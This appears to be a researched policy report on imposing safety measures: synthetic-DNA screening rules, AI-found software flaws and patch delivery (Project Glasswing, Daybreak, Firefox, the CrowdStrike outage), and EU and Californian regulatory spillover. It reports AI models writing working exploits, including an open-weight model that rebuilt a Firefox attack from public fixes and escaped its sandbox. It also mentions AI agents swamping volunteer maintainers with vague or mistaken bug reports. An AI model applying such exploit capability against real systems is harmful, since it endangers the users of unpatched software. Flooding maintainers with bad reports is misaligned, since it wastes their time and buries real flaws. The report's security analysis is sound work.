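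American buyers account for around 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins argue that American requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would also comply to keep their American customers. The estimate of half is too high for the November policy, because many of the purchases are made by pharmaceutical companies and other private buyers, whom it doesn't cover. NTI also notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer don't have to screen the private ones. Many probably will, because they will already have the software and staff.

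### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA without sending each sequence to a supplier. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, as earlier American guidance recommended, but this check doesn't control what the buyer makes later.

The new policy requires synthesisers sold to funded researchers to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Bill Foster wants similar automatic enforcement for AI chips. Both approaches have the same weakness, which is that they don't cover equipment already in use. The DNA policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require them to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of older machines in an interview with *Science*, which 王 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

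### Rules that would cover every customer

Several governments are considering rules that would apply no matter who pays for the research. Mehta and Hopkins describe the European proposals and the existing British guidance.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
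| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Gene synthesis suppliers | Before Congress |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

The EU proposal would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The American bill would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to combine that bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in 2027. China has no national screening requirement.

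A legal duty to screen orders has unusually broad support. In a June 2026 open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They argued that a lack of expertise has kept most people from making biological weapons, and that AI could weaken this barrier. Gammack and several large suppliers also want a law, partly because it would make their competitors pay the same costs.

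That last motive deserves some suspicion, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench large companies at the expense of smaller ones, and suggest that small suppliers could buy screening from specialised firms. Requirements that differ between countries would make this harder, a concern that *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) also raises. But cost is a weaker objection to a law than to voluntary screening, because careful suppliers don't lose orders to careless ones when the law covers everyone.

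Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a company's unpublished sequence may be the most valuable part of a new drug. The company may not want outside screening firms to see the sequence or suppliers to keep it for eight years. If suppliers screened orders on their own computers, fewer people would see them, but suppliers would still need to keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence back to its buyer.

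Screening can also delay legitimate research, since people who develop vaccines and treatments have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. New companies and independent researchers may struggle to establish their identity, which a well-known institute can do easily. Monrad and colleagues' targets include both security and cheap, easy access for legitimate customers. Suppliers' ability to meet both will depend mostly on how many harmless orders their software flags and how quickly their staff can clear them.

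These objections are better reasons to fund screening properly, and none is a good reason to let some suppliers skip it entirely. The November policy makes NIST's duties depend on available money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for the biosafety officers at research institutions. He also pointed out that a supplier can't see what a customer buys elsewhere. Gronvall considers screening necessary but noted that people can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole new sequence. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

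## Software flaws found by AI and the companies that can patch them

Microsoft's researchers could offer DNA suppliers a patch for their screening software, but couldn't make them install it. The maker of a browser or phone can often get its patches installed, because its products download updates automatically. This ability became more valuable in 2026, when AI models began to find security flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to their strongest models so that the defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

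### From discovery to protection

wolfSSL is an encryption library built into billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge website certificates.

When Anthropic's models find a possible flaw in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, an outside security firm usually tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the firm judges how serious it is and writes a report for the code's maintainers, who have to understand the problem, write a fix and release a new version. The wolfSSL flaw has been patched through this process.

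A patch at this stage means only that a safe version exists. A company that makes routers using wolfSSL has to add the new version to its software and offer an update, which the router's owner may have to install by hand. If the company has closed or no longer supports that model, the router keeps the flaw for as long as it is in use.

A browser's maker does nearly all of this. Firefox normally downloads a new version in the background and switches to it at the next restart, so most people get the fix without making a decision.

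Company servers are harder to update, because a new version of a library can break the programs that depend on it. IBM and Red Hat run a service called Lightwell that rewrites fixes to fit the old versions companies still use. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Lightwell fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. Lightwell's customers are exposed until they apply the fixes, and everyone else has to wait for a public release.

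An industrial operator may have to stop a production line or power station to install an update. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* describes a test in which OpenAI's models found two unknown flaws in the engineering software of a simulated power plant. An attacker could have used the flaws to read the logic that trips the circuit breakers.

### Project Glasswing

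Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. According to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026), these organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

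By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't report in its update how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

Anthropic publishes more about the open-source projects it scans itself. The table combines the May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) preserved on a mailing list, with those on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updates.

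| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers wanted unreviewed reports.

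Between the two dates, reports grew by about 21 a day but patches by only about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers will reject some reports and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of the 530 serious ones reported. The others were still open, so the true average must be longer.

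Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the project since April, calls the results a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault reports the same figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The dashboard shows 629 fixes for the same date, and neither Anthropic nor Garrity explains the difference. But 217 is probably too low, because Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear together with a fix.

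Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because flaws were fixed early. His more convincing criticism is that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the two months when Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

Companies that scanned their own code patched flaws much faster than open-source projects did. They patched more than 2,100 in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that uses one of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

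### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* lists Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Oracle among the companies with access to its models for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that OpenAI fully released GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, but only to defenders whose identity and purpose it had checked. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security companies would build the models into products their customers already use.

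OpenAI reports much larger numbers than Anthropic. Its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. People have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software has marked over 500,000 as fixed. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 629 patches, because a finding can be much less serious than a confirmed flaw, and many of the users were presumably fixing their own code.

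In November OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, again to a small group of specialists. It reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, and wrote working attacks for 948 of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same search tool. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers reports on 304 serious flaws, each with a proposed fix.

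### What happened with Firefox

Mozilla writes most of Firefox's code and controls its updates. In February 2026 it used an earlier Claude model to scan nearly 6,000 files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the scan produced 112 reports, 22 of which were security bugs.

Mythos Preview then found 271 more bugs, which Mozilla fixed in April with Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, not that anyone has built an attack. An attack would usually require several bugs, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed compartment with little access to the rest of the computer.

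In one of the bugs, Firefox stored the row count for a table on a web page in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. A page could get around the check on this limit by adding more rows than that, which made the count overflow. Automated tests that feed a browser random input had missed the bug for years.

Mozilla had tried older AI models, but they raised too many false alarms. The new system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, so engineers don't have to examine any it can't reproduce. The fixes still took a lot of work. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

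Automatic updates then delivered the fixes to most users, but some computers are too old to run the new version. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* notes that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, doesn't run on Windows 8.1, macOS 10.14 or older versions of either. Mozilla plans to update an earlier version of Firefox for these systems until March 2027. After that, their owners will need a newer system or a different browser.

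Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued in April that AI would eventually favour defenders, because "the defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all. Attackers used to profit from flaws that took experts months to find, and that advantage shrinks when everyone can find them easily. Mozilla may be right, but defenders aren't close to finding every flaw. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with several generations of models when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws.

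### Maintainers who can't keep up

Few open-source projects have a staff like Mozilla's. Most rely on volunteers to maintain them. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described how AI agents were flooding these volunteers with vague or mistaken reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data transfer tool curl, had stopped paying for bug reports in January because so many were worthless.

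Then the reports improved, and maintainers had more work because they have to fix real flaws but can dismiss false reports. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL used to receive about nine security messages a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

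Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October it introduced OSS Scanner, a service that projects can choose to join. Garrity objects that the service leaves maintainers to do the checking that security firms did before. Of 34 reports published by curl, the project had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet decided on nine. It had therefore confirmed 24% of the reports it had decided, compared with 94% for flaws reviewed by the firms. The gap is large enough to matter, although curl is only one project and its code had already been searched many times.

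Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have provided $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers check and fix flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. Companies have also formed several alliances for this work. The US government started a programme called Gold Eagle, meant to create a central clearinghouse for flaws. This could reduce duplicate reports by showing which flaws have already been reported.

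AI can also write fixes, but a maintainer still has to check that they don't break anything. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* quotes OpenAI making a similar point: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Holding reports back is also risky, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw. The best compromise is probably to send maintainers the most serious flaws first, already confirmed and with a tested fix.

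### Attacks built from published fixes

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a change before users receive the version that contains it. Security engineers call the delay between the public change and the release the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave the public changes to Firefox's code to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page.

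*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that GLM 5.3's attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop. Only part of the attack came from published fixes. To escape the sandbox, the model used an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

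Firefox 158 and 159 came out two weeks apart. If Mozilla had published a fix just after the first release and shipped it with the second, an attacker who needed two days to build an attack would have had 12 days to use it.

Mozilla has shortened this period by releasing new versions more often since September. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that Mozilla keeps the details of security bugs private until most users have the update. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also wants to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times. An attacker who works out the flaw in one layer from its fix would then have fewer clues to the flaw in another.

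Secrecy alone can't solve the problem. By convention, researchers wait around 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the details of a flaw, so that people have time to update. That delay protects far fewer people if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the patch within two days. Companies that test updates for weeks before installing them now take a greater risk, and the owner of a router that its maker no longer updates can only replace it.

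### Companies without early access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their best models first, and everyone else had to wait. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. After the expansion in June, Glasswing had about 200 partners, or one in a thousand if 200,000 need access.

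Anthropic's defence is that it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. An iPhone owner benefits when Apple finds and fixes a flaw, even if they never use Mythos Preview. Early access is therefore a reasonable way to protect people who use the partners' products and install updates. It does little for a hospital that runs its own scheduling program, because no partner maintains that code.

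The hospital also has limited time. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By October, GLM 5.3 could attack Firefox, although it doesn't necessarily match Mythos Preview in other ways. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access for the defenders who need it most. This could help some of those left out, if they also have people to fix the flaws the models find.

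### CrowdStrike's faulty update

All this favours companies that can update everyone quickly, but such updates can go badly wrong, as one did at CrowdStrike, a security company that later joined both Glasswing and Daybreak. Its Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel to detect attacks, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent Falcon a small file with instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. The file required Falcon to examine 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

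Microsoft estimated that the file disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers which hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Thousands of organisations had to repair these machines one at a time, by starting each in a special mode and deleting the file.

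Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind so that others would find any faults first. That setting applied only to the Falcon program itself, so these customers received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

A trial on a small share of machines would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the fault would have been obvious. An hour's wait adds almost nothing to a browser's patch gap of up to two weeks. The delay does more harm when the update is meant to stop an attack that has already begun, but even then a short trial is usually worth it for software that can disable the whole computer.

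CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages and to let customers delay them. Customers who delay the files are less likely to receive a faulty one but stay exposed to new attacks for longer.

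## Regulatory spillover from the EU and California

EU rules cover only activity with some connection to the EU, but a company that sells one product worldwide may change it everywhere to keep its European customers. Whether it does so depends largely on the cost of making a separate European version, which is often low for websites and AI features.

### When companies follow a foreign rule

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that it depends on five conditions.

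- Market size: companies can't afford to give up the customers.
- Regulatory capacity: the government has institutions able to write and enforce good rules.
- Strict rules: the government is willing to go further than others. If another large market had a stricter rule, companies would adapt to that one.
- Targets that can't move away: investors can shift their capital to another country, but a company can't move Europe's shoppers out of reach of European law.
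- Non-divisibility: the company can't make separate versions for different regions, or it would cost too much.

A regulator needs the last condition because its authority usually stops at the border. Google didn't need it for Chrome's warnings, which it could show in every country.

Bradford gives three reasons a company may be unable to divide its product. The reason can be legal, as with a global merger, which two companies can't complete in some countries and cancel in others. It can be technical, if the company can't separate the data or services it provides to different regions. Or it can be economic, because one large production run is cheaper than several small ones. Some companies that could divide their products choose not to, because they want the same reputation everywhere.

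When companies apply an EU rule worldwide, lawyers call this a de facto Brussels effect. If other governments copy the rule into their own laws, the effect is de jure. Bradford (2014) argues in *Exporting Standards* that a de facto effect can lead to a de jure one. An exporter that already meets the European standard may lobby for the same law at home so that local competitors bear the same cost.

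The difference matters for safety because a company that follows a foreign rule voluntarily can stop whenever it becomes cheaper to make separate versions for different markets, and its local competitors may never have followed the rule at all. A national law binds all of them, provided that someone enforces it.

### California's cars

The older name for such spillover, the California effect, comes from the political scientist David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up*. California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. In the popular account, carmakers found it too expensive to build a separate car for California and sold the cleaner one everywhere.

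Vogel did not claim this, as Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). Vogel described how strict rules in some places gave companies a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. Federal law also lets other states adopt California's standards. The cleaner car therefore spread at least partly because governments required it, so its spread is weak evidence that the cost of making separate versions is enough to get companies to follow one standard everywhere.

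### What European privacy law did to websites elsewhere

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how organisations may use personal data and gives people rights such as having their data deleted. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They counted the outside domains each homepage contacted, for example to load ads or measure traffic, and estimated how much that number changed immediately when the law took effect. The average site contacted 15.6 such domains, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor.

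| Website based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence of spillover. These sites had no legal duty to change, yet on average they cut their contacts slightly. The cut was small, at roughly one domain for every three websites:

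0.022 × 15.3 ≈ 0.34

The decline was also brief. By November 2018, these sites contacted more outside domains than before the law. Their use of outside cookies also returned to its earlier level, then fell again in October. That second fall affected all four groups, and Peukert and colleagues suggest it may have been a response to new tracking protection in Safari and Firefox.

Even the small initial change may have had another cause. The law affected so many websites that the researchers had no clearly unaffected group for comparison. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, describes this as a general difficulty in studying the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues checked one other possible cause, the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which broke two months earlier. Contacts with other companies' domains also fell in May, so the scandal can't explain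 the whole change.

Some site owners may have dropped an advertising partner out of caution, because it wasn't always clear whether a foreign site with a few European visitors was "targeting" Europeans. If so, they acted mainly because they feared the law, rather than to avoid the cost of running two versions.

The GDPR also had the unwelcome side effect of increasing Google's share of the market for these outside services by about 0.27 percentage points, from 29.7%. Google, the largest supplier, lost some business, but its competitors lost proportionally more.

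### What American users got

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators saw this as the Brussels effect at work. Frankenreiter examined whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites each week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular in the United States and run by companies outside the EU, and the rest were important sites in Germany and the UK.

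Many of the American policies changed when the law took effect. In the two weeks around that date, almost 20% of the average policy's text was new. But the new text didn't necessarily give Americans new rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but it reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Amazon and WhatsApp rewrote only their European policies.

Frankenreiter therefore had a random sample of policies read by hand, including those of 150 American sites. Each policy received one point for each of nine GDPR requirements it met. In October 2018 the American sites averaged 2.98 points for their treatment of EU customers and 1.23 for US customers. Fifty-two of the 150 sites met most of the requirements for EU customers, but only 10 did for US customers. Frankenreiter wrote in ProMarket that Google's and Facebook's worldwide policies were "outliers, not the norm".

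He also found that, among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for anyone, those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans the same rights. If the cost of separate versions had been the main reason to treat everyone alike, the opposite should have been true, because a large company can more easily pay for two systems. Large companies may have wanted to look responsible, or expected customers to value privacy.

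A company may protect users' data less or more than its privacy policy promises. But in the United States, a company that breaks its policy risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, and the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies quietly gave Americans the rights they had reserved for Europeans.

### Why the studies differ

Peukert and colleagues found spillover in what websites' code did, while Frankenreiter found little in what companies promised. These results are compatible. A site's homepage often has the same code for every visitor, so removing an advertising partner for Europeans can remove it for Americans as well. But a company can limit the right of deletion to Europeans with one sentence in its privacy policy. Frankenreiter acknowledges that his method would miss the kind of changes that Peukert and colleagues found.

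The studies also sampled different sites. Peukert and colleagues sampled mostly little-known sites, which accounted for most of the change. They found no clear drop among the world's 1,000 most popular sites, the kind Frankenreiter studied.

The studies also set different thresholds. An average fall of 2.2% could come from a few websites making large changes while most did nothing. Frankenreiter asked whether Americans received most of the rights that Europeans have. Frankenreiter's result is the better guide to whether a strict European rule will protect people elsewhere, because a brief reduction in tracking is worth much less than a lasting right.

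Even software can often be split into different versions for different jurisdictions. Frankenreiter cites work by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that many websites handled cookies differently for visitors inside and outside the EU. A website can usually tell roughly where a visitor is, so it can show the strict version only where the law requires it.

### The AI Act, predicted and observed

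The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that parts of it would spread abroad through both companies and other governments. They were most confident about large American companies whose products the Act classifies as high-risk, a group they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to apply the rules abroad to medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

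Nobody can test that prediction yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply. They will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time, but it also makes the next deadline less credible. As with Google's repeatedly postponed cookie ban, a company that expects another delay has little reason to prepare early.

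Siegmann and Anderljung were more accurate about foundation models, the large models that developers use to build many different products. The proposal had no special rules for these, but they noted that lawmakers might add some and that companies might then follow them worldwide. Lawmakers did add rules, and since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

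The Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

These signatures fit the prediction, since most of the companies are American and sell much the same models everywhere. But they are weak evidence that the EU changed what the companies do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own procedures for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act was final. The Act may still make it harder for these companies to abandon their procedures later, and it also covers developers that had no such procedures.

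Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU investigations of technology companies usually take years, so after only a few months it's too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

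Other governments have copied the EU's AI Act less than its enthusiasts hoped. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the Act in placing extra duties on systems that greatly affect people's lives. But its fines stop at 30 million won, or about $20,000, so a company that ignores it risks far less than it would under the EU's law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was less likely than China to copy the Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law.

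### Products that Europeans got late

A company can withhold one product from the European market even though, as Bradford writes, leaving that market is rarely an option. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. The features arrived the following spring. Meta's 2024 licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

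These cases show how easily an AI company can treat Europe as a separate region, but they don't test the AI Act, because privacy and competition law played the largest part in them. Siegmann and Anderljung had guessed that most of the Digital Markets Act would have no strong effect on what companies did outside Europe.

The delays also change who a strict rule helps and harms, and they don't spread safety improvements beyond Europe. Withholding an unsafe product protects Europeans but leaves everyone else exposed. If the product is safe and useful, Europeans lose access to it for a while and nobody elsewhere gains.

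### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. They must also report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law.

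| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the model | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Company revenue for the main duties | Any | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
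| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In effect from | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York's decision to follow California is a de jure California effect, much closer to Vogel's account than to the popular story about cars. The decision also suited the developers, who could prepare one set of documents for both states.

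The California and New York laws still aren't identical. Frankenreiter notes that when each of two laws requires something the other doesn't, the strictest standard is a combination of both. A developer that wants one procedure for both states has to report every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, and the most urgent ones within 24 hours, as California requires. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. For a company that already complies in California and New York, a third state's law matters mainly if it adds requirements.

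When a company publishes its safety plan for California, anyone in the world can read it and point out if the company breaks it. The state laws therefore spread information well, but they do much less to spread any particular safety technology, because a developer can often comply by describing its safety practices, even if it does little.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while a first violation in New York would cost at most $1 million. The federal government could also block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them.

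### A switch and a training run

Suppose a company earns E from its European customers. Complying there costs c, applying the same change in the rest of the world costs another r in lost sales or quality, and maintaining two versions costs D. The company has three choices:

- leave Europe and earn 0 there;
- keep two versions and earn E − c − D;
- change the product everywhere and earn E − c − r.

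The company changes the product everywhere if D is larger than r and E is larger than c + r. This example uses E = 100, c = 10 and r = 40 to compare a product feature with a change to how the company trains its model.

| Choice | Product feature (D = 2) | Model training (D = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Europe | 0 | 0 |
| Keep two versions | 88 | −210 |
| Change it everywhere | 50 | 50 |

Companies can easily switch off a feature in one region. When Facebook updated its privacy practices in 2018, users in the EU had to turn on face recognition themselves, while it was on by default for many Americans. The AI Act bans the use of tools that infer emotions from people's faces in most workplaces, but an AI company can remove such a tool from its European service and keep selling it elsewhere.

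Training is different because its results are spread through the whole model. Suppose a rule led a developer to remove detailed virology papers from the training data to limit what the model knows about making viruses. The developer couldn't restore that knowledge for American users by changing a setting. It would have to train a second large model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking because the two versions separate early in development.

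The high cost of a second model can also make a company leave a market. If European customers brought in only 40 instead of 100, the company would lose 10 by changing the model everywhere, so it would leave Europe. A rule that is hard to confine to one region will therefore spread only if that region is a large market.

Some parts of training are easier to split by region than others. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of data and then adjust its behaviour in a much shorter second stage. If making a separate European version of that second stage reduced D to 20, the company would earn 70 by keeping two versions, compared with 50 by making the change worldwide. A filter that checks users' requests on the company's own servers costs even less to apply in one region.

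This limits how far the AI Act can spread particular safety technologies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks but leaves them considerable freedom in how. A developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, which would protect people everywhere, or filter only requests from Europe, which would let an attacker use the unfiltered version from another country. A biological weapon released there could still reach Europe.

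Testing before release is more likely to help everyone. If the European and American services use the same model, any dangerous ability the developer finds while testing for the Commission exists in both. The developer could fix the problem only in Europe, but it would then be knowingly selling the dangerous version to everyone else, and would probably be held responsible if that version caused harm.

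Spillover isn't always desirable. Frankenreiter notes in ProMarket that the same mechanism that might improve Americans' privacy could also lead companies to censor speech that is legal in the United States. Americans also have no vote on European law, and a mistaken European rule about AI training would be as hard to confine to Europe as a good one.

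## Which AI safety technologies have an actor that could impose them

A future invention will spread all at once only if someone can impose it. Imposing a technology means getting enough other parties to use it for it to serve its main purpose. The table applies the five conditions to ten AI safety technologies.

| Technology | Candidate actor | Reach | Automatic enforcement | Cheap compliance | Costly exit | Willingness | Who could impose it |
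|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer file formats for models | Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | One actor |
| Location checks on new chips | US government, through Nvidia | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | One actor |
| Watermarks in AI output | Makers of the main AI models | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | A handful |
| Signed records of a picture's origin | Large social media platforms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | A handful |
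| Customer checks for large cloud orders | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | A handful |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Leading AI developers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | A handful |
| DNA screening | US, EU and China | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | A handful |
| Misuse filters | Leading AI developers | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Patches for flaws found by AI | Thousands of software makers | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Nobody |
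| AI without goals of its own | Leading AI developers | Partly | No | No | No | No | Nobody |

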